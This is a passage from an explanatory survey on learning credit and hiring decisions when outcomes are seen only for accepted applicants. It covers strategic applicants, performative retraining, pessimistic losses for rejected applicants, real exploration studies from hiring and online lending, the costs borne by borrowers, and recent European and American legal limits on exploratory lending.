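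The learner has to tell applicants which rule it has drawn before they choose what to report. If applicants know only the probability of each rule, regret can grow in proportion to T. The model leaves out that a real bank would attract different applicants if it announced that it would accept everybody.

### Noisy outcomes and secret rules

*Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) replaces the linear profit with a yes-or-no label that the lender sees only after accepting an applicant. It assumes that some linear rule gives each applicant's more likely label, and that the true label differs from it with a probability that varies between applicants but stays below a fixed limit under one half. This limit is a demanding condition for credit. If it were 0.3, for example, no applicant could have a repayment probability between 30 and 70 percent.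 Under these assumptions, the paper's algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) also combines gaming with scarce labels, but its learner pays experts for the labels it chooses and does not have to accept anyone to get them.

These models usually assume that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. But Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) note in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that some decision-makers keep their rule secret because they believe this prevents errors caused by gaming. Secrecy would undermine the test that Harris and colleagues use to identify trustworthy reports, because an applicant who has to guess the cutoff may exaggerate more than necessary and land well above it. Their test can allow for overshooting, but only if the amount is bounded.

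### Retraining on a population that responds

A lender can retrain its model as its applicants change instead of modelling each applicant's response. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues developed a theory of this approach, called *performative prediction*, in which the population D(θ) depends on the model θ that the lender uses. The lender collects data under its current model, finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, switches to that model and repeats.

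A model is *stable* if retraining on the population it produces gives the same model back. Retraining converges to a stable model if

η = εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β measures how much the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most η. With η = ½, ten retrainings reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. A stable model may not be the best one, since a different model might produce applicants who are more creditworthy or easier to judge.

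This result requires outcomes for the whole population. Valdrighi and colleagues showed with their two-point example that when outcomes are seen only for accepted applicants, a single retraining can produce a model as far as possible from the right one.

### Assuming the worst about rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues' method uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and a pessimistic one for rejected applicants. For each rejected applicant, the lender knows only that the repayment probability α lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If the model's loss would be ℓ₁ after repayment and ℓ₀ after default, its expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ, where Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. This is linear in α, so it is highest at l or u.

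Suppose the model gives a rejected applicant a 20 percent chance of repaying, and the limits are 10 and 40 percent. The expected logistic loss is 0.36 if the true chance is 10 percent and 0.78 if it is 40 percent, so the worst case is 0.78. Instead of this maximum, the method minimises a smooth function that is always larger, by at most log 2, or about 0.69:

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

The limits on an applicant's chance of repaying can start at 0 and 1, which requires no assumptions. They tighten if similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the probability changes by at most 0.01 per point of credit score, and that borrowers with a score of 650 repay 70 percent of the time. An applicant with a score of 600 then has between a 20 and 100 percent chance of repaying. If an earlier model also accepted people with a score of 620, and half of them repaid, the range narrows to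 between 30 and 70 percent. The lender keeps outcomes from all its earlier models, so the range for a given applicant never widens. If the model can change people's chances of repaying, the lender allows a wider margin when using outcomes from an older model.

The width of these ranges determines how far missing labels can push the model off course. For a logistic model whose feature vectors have length at most R, one retraining with the pessimistic loss ends within

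(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

of where retraining with every outcome would end. O is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a rejected one, so only rejected applicants count. If κ is the largest one-step gap for any current model, the distance from the stable model is eventually at most κ/(1 − η).

For example, suppose every model rejects 40 percent of applicants and their ranges are 0.1 wide on average. With R = γ = 1 and η = ½, the eventual distance is at most 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. With limits of 0 and 1, the bound would be 0.8. The theorem shows only that the distance eventually stays within the bound, not that the model converges.

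### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on FICO data, 12 percent of them Black and 88 percent white. In each of 400 rounds, the lender saw 100,000 applicants, accepted those with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50 percent, and retrained a logistic regression with a penalty for unequal scores between the groups.

Credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed in response to the model by

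50 × (true repayment probability − 0.5) × predicted repayment probability.

An applicant with a 90 percent chance of repaying and a predicted chance of 80 percent gained 16 points, while one with a 20 percent chance and a prediction of 30 percent lost 4.5 points. Outcomes then depended on the new scores, so these were real changes in creditworthiness and not gaming.

The average range for rejected applicants quickly narrowed from 0 to 100 percent to a width of about 10 percentage points, and ended at 16 to 24 percent. The method's loss and its gap in acceptance between groups were close to those of a lender that saw every outcome, and its coefficients ended closer to the stable model's than those of any other method without full labels. Retraining only on accepted applicants produced coefficients further from the stable model's, and adding data from the previous two rounds made almost no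 difference. An inverse-probability weighting method diverged, possibly because a hard cutoff leaves no overlap.

Being closest to the stable model does not always lower the loss. When the population responded more strongly, the pseudo-label method of Chang and Wiens also matched the loss of the lender with full information, although its coefficients were further from the stable model's. The experiment probably does not meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. The guaranteed curvature γ comes only from a small penalty on the coefficients, so η would be below 1 only if the population hardly responded.

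In these runs, the lender knew L, the fastest rate at which repayment probability can change with the features. The table shows the results when the lender used a different value.

| Value of L | Distance from the stable model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.15 (true value) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 0.287 (estimated) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

Setting L too low worked best here because it narrowed the ranges, but the ranges may then exclude the true probability, and the guarantee no longer holds. The estimate in the last row came from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. With 200, the estimate was 0.457, and with 10,000 it was 0.207. A lender with a hard cutoff cannot learn L from its own loans, because they don't show how quickly repayment declines among applicants below the cutoff. It needs expert knowledge, or it has to accept some applicants at random.

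### What each method must know, and why caution is not optimism

| | Harris and colleagues | Hutton and colleagues | Valdrighi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How applicants respond | gaming, up to a distance δ | gaming, by a fixed set of alterations | gaming or real change, if not too strong |
| What the lender must know | δ | the possible alterations | limits on rejected applicants' repayment probabilities |
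| Outcomes seen | accepted only | everyone | accepted only |
| Guarantee | low strategic regret | low Stackelberg regret | bounded distance from a stable model |

Overestimating δ in Harris and colleagues' algorithm causes a steady loss. In the one-feature example, if the lender thought applicants could add 15 points, it would set its cutoff at 75 and reject everyone with a true score between 60 and 65. It would still learn the right relationship between scores and profit, because reports above the cutoff would remain true.

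Valdrighi and colleagues' ranges resemble the confidence intervals that optimistic methods use, but they lead to different decisions. Suppose the break-even probability is 50 percent and a rejected applicant's range is 20 to 70 percent. An optimistic lender makes the loan because 70 percent is above break-even, and the outcome narrows the range. A model trained with the pessimistic loss, if flexible enough to fit each kind of applicant separately, would predict about 46 percent and reject the applicant. Such a model accepts an applicant only if the middle of the range is above 50 percent.

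Caution limits how much the missing outcomes can distort the model, but it gives the lender no reason to collect them. If the true repayment rate in this example is 65 percent, the cautious lender can keep rejecting these applicants indefinitely, unless loans to similar people happen to narrow the range. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest extending their method to policies that accept some applicants at random.

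## Exploration in real lending and hiring: results, burdens and legal limits

Companies rarely publish what happens when they accept people their models would reject. The best evidence comes from a study that simulates exploration using an employer's past applications, and from a lender that made almost 2,000 loans without scoring the applicants.

### Choosing whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters there reject about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés alone. Here an interview counts as an acceptance, and the label is 1 if an interview would lead to a hire.

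They trained a logistic regression on the 2,617 people whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used it to screen the 39,947 who applied later. A greedy version picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring version added a confidence bonus for unfamiliar kinds of applicant. Both versions retrained after every 100 applicants and picked as many people each month as the recruiters had.

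The table shows whom each method would have interviewed. About 13 percent of the applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| Method | Black or Hispanic | Women | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The company never interviewed many of the people the models picked, so the models' hiring rates are estimates. Li and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting, which assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond the data. This is more plausible here than in most lending, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw their details in standard fields. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the picks of strict and lenient recruiters can be compared. The few people whom strict recruiters picked did no better at interview than the larger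 number whom lenient ones picked, which suggests that recruiters could not spot hidden talent.

A second comparison covers only people the company interviewed, so it needs no weighting but leaves out everyone the recruiters turned away. Li and colleagues ranked the interviewees with the exploring model and with a model of the recruiters' preferences, then took the top half of each ranking. The company hired 17 percent of the people who were only in the exploring model's top half, and 6 percent of those who were only in the recruiter model's.

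The third covers borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5 percent of those with above-median scores from the exploring model and 6.3 percent of the rest. Li and colleagues count this as further support, but the standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The improvement over recruiters came from better prediction rather than exploration, since the greedy model did at least as well as the exploring one. Neither model visibly improved during the 16 months. The study therefore supports exploration mainly for its effect on who gets an interview. The exploring model picked almost six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the greedy one, and the difference in hiring rates over time was not statistically significant. In a separate simulation where applicants' chances of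 being hired changed over time, Li and colleagues found that exploration helped the model learn.

The exploring model could use race, ethnicity and gender. When it couldn't use them, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share, and its hiring rate fell slightly. A greedy model with quotas matching the applicant pool did much worse, with a hiring rate of about 10 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this to applications arriving on a rolling basis, because the quota made the model pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 applications, however strong the candidates in that batch were.

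None of these models decided who was interviewed, and they could retrain only on outcomes for people the recruiters had also picked. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it learned from those five. Its estimates for such applicants therefore stayed uncertain for longer than a live system's would, which may have inflated the share of unusual candidates it selected. Recruiters might also ignore a live system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which caseworkers largely disregarded a tool that recommended employment programmes.

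### Loans made without scoring

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo accepted 39,579 applicants in the usual way, rejected 18,047 and approved another 1,967 at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper on the same data, confirms that the randomly approved group got loans without scoring. A loan counted as a failure if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

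The failure rate was 39 percent for the ordinary loans and 66 percent for the random ones. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40 percent. If the random loans represent all applicants, between 73 and 84 percent of the people Monedo normally rejected would not have repaid. The scoring was therefore useful, but Monedo also turned away many people who would have repaid.

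Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans only to test models, so their results show how badly a lender can misjudge a model without such loans, but not how much a model would improve by training on them. Estimates of a model's AUC, its ability to rank good borrowers above bad ones, were typically off by 0.12 when based only on accepted applicants. A method that also simulated outcomes for rejected applicants, using their earlier credit scores, cut this error to 0.01.

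The random loans also allowed a rare fair test of reject inference and other corrections for missing outcomes. Five of the nine corrections ranked below ignoring the rejected applicants. The best correction, which assigned labels only to carefully chosen rejected applicants, raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. Among the applicants a lender would accept, it lowered the failure rate from 23.9 to 22.1 percent.

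The paper does not report what the random loans cost, but a rough estimate is possible from its profit model, which assumes an average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33 percent. If the lender also loses half of what a defaulter owes, a loan with a 66 percent chance of default loses about $80 on average, or $158,000 for all 1,967 random loans. These assumptions come partly from American data and probably do not match Monedo's business, since they would make its ordinary loans unprofitable too.

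Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that more accurate testing would help a lender choose its acceptance rate and earn up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent, or $21 on a $375 loan. They also report a gain of $29.27 per loan, which is inconsistent with this maximum. If random loans improved the choice of acceptance rate as much as their method did, the lender would need at least 7,400 later loans to recover the $158,000. The loans and defaults in this study were real, but the profits were simulated.

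Such data are very scarce. Kozodoi and colleagues know of only three earlier papers that used a similar sample, all by Banasik, Crook and a co-author.

### Who bears the cost

An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of a candidate's time, but a failed loan can leave the borrower with debt, fees and a damaged credit record. The lender's regret includes none of these harms to the borrower.

Suppose a borrower gains 100 from a loan they repay and loses 300 from one they default on. The loan benefits them on average only if their chance of repaying is above 75 percent. A lender that breaks even at 50 percent might explore by accepting someone with an estimated 40 percent chance of repaying. If the estimate is right, that borrower loses 140 on average.

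In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. They also show that one group's presence can worsen decisions for another, and that in some cases no algorithm can avoid this.

A lender that explores where it knows least will make more exploratory loans to groups it used to exclude. This helps a group whose members mostly repay, because they get loans that the lender was wrongly refusing. If most members would default, the same policy concentrates debt in a group that may already be poor.

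Refusing to explore also harms people, though less visibly. The greedy lender that wrongly shut out a group with a 70 percent repayment rate turned away 700 people who would have repaid for every 1,000 it rejected. A few trial loans would probably have ended the exclusion. The case for exploration is therefore strongest when the lender is uncertain and a few outcomes could change its policy, and weak when the lender already has good evidence that most of the applicants would default.

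Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016) that common safeguards may not work well for systems that experiment on people automatically. Consent in lending is a good example. A lender could tell applicants that its model predicts they will struggle to repay, and let them decide whether to borrow. But those who went ahead might be unusually confident or desperate, so their outcomes would not represent the whole group. Someone who urgently needs money may also feel unable to refuse.

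### Smaller loans, trial periods and insurance

Smaller first loans reduce the harm to both sides. If a lender loses 90 when a full loan defaults, it loses about 9 on a loan a tenth of the size. But someone who can repay $100 may be unable to repay $1,000, so the lender would have to increase the amount in steps and keep learning at each step. Kozodoi and colleagues did not test this.

*Exploration for Human Capital*, a study of the job market for MBA graduates, finds that firms are less willing to hire when they are unsure how well candidates fit their industry, especially if firing and replacing people is expensive. It also finds that firms value probationary work, which lets them learn about a candidate before fully committing. The study does not show that candidates benefit, and someone who leaves a secure job for a trial takes on much of the risk.

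Insurance could spread the cost of exploration over all borrowers. If 2 percent of loans were exploratory and each lost $80, a charge of $1.60 on every loan would cover the losses. But this protects only the lender. To protect the borrower, the insurance would also have to cancel the debt, and borrowers who expected that might be less likely to repay. Their outcomes would then be a poor guide to whether they would repay an ordinary loan.

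### The European limit on lending to likely defaulters

New European rules on consumer credit have applied since 20 November 2026, according to the timetable in EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Article 18(6) of the directive, reproduced on the legal reference site Lawplayer, permits a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is "likely" to meet the obligations. A lender therefore may not make a consumer loan to someone it has assessed as likely to default, even to gather information.

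This appears to rule out random approvals without any assessment, like Monedo's. It also rules out the accept-everyone phase of some fair algorithms, unless every applicant passes the assessment.

The directive still leaves room for some exploration, because a loan can be unprofitable even when the borrower will probably repay. For example, a lender that needs a 90 percent chance of repayment to break even would lose money on average on applicants with an 80 percent chance, even though they are likely to meet their obligations. Article 18(6) does not define "likely" as a percentage. If it means more likely than not, this lender could explore among applicants whose chance of repaying is between 50 and 90 percent.

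Optimistic algorithms raise a harder problem. Suppose a lender's best estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying is 40 percent, but anything up to 70 percent is plausible. A confidence-bound rule with a 50 percent cutoff would accept the applicant. But the lender's own assessment is that the applicant will probably default, so the natural reading of Article 18(6) is that the lender must refuse. The lender could instead gather more information before deciding. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, assessments should use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other circumstances, and consumers can ask for human intervention when the assessment involves automated processing.

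### American rules on exploring by group

In the United States, the main limit on directing exploration towards particular groups is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation concerns discrimination, while other federal rules cover whether borrowers can afford mortgages and credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026.

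Giving every rejected applicant the same small chance of a loan treats all groups alike. A confidence bonus that depends only on financial features can also be lawful. But under the official commentary, a credit scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable, so a lender could not copy the version of Li and colleagues' model that used race and gender. A lender also may not use a neutral criterion, such as neighbourhood, as a stand-in for race in order to favour or disadvantage a group.

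*Special purpose credit programmes* used to provide an exemption. They let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups and, in some cases, restrict it to people who shared a protected characteristic. The new rule makes this much harder for for-profit lenders.

| | Old rule | Since 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the programme may serve | people who probably would not get credit, or would get worse terms | people who would not get credit under the lender's standards |
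| Eligibility by race, colour, national origin or sex | allowed | forbidden |
| Eligibility by another protected characteristic, such as religion | allowed | allowed only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused because of it |

The last condition is very difficult to meet. A lender would have to show that, without the programme, it would illegally refuse people because of their religion. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) concludes that the new requirements practically eliminate these programmes for profit-making lenders. The rules for non-profit programmes have not changed.

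Lenders can still base exploration on criteria other than protected characteristics. The CFPB commentary gives the example of new products for people who fail the usual standards because they have little credit experience or have borrowed from sources that may not report to credit bureaus. A lender's predictions for these applicants are likely to be uncertain.

Regulators have also discouraged special purpose programmes. In June 2026 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how to run them, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that in August the Trump administration issued guidance forbidding such programmes, and that some banks had already closed theirs.

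The April rule also removed a legal reason to explore. Regulation B previously recognised the "effects test", which came from employment law. Under this test, a neutral lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be challenged if there was a less discriminatory alternative. A group that a greedy lender kept rejecting for lack of data might have argued that exploration was such an alternative. Under the new text, the Act does not provide for this test. NCLC notes that similar claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other housing loans, and under some state laws for other credit.

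Two lawsuits could reverse these changes. Fair-housing groups and others filed the first on 27 May 2026 in Washington, D.C. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October.

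In employment, the Supreme Court has held that the Civil Rights Act allows claims based on disproportionate effects, although a 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to avoid relying on such claims where possible. An employer that adopted Li and colleagues' greedy model, which more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants, could face such a claim. Giving applicants a bonus based on race would carry a different risk, because it treats individuals differently on a protected ground. The exploring model that ignored race, ethnicity and gender avoids this explicit difference in treatment.
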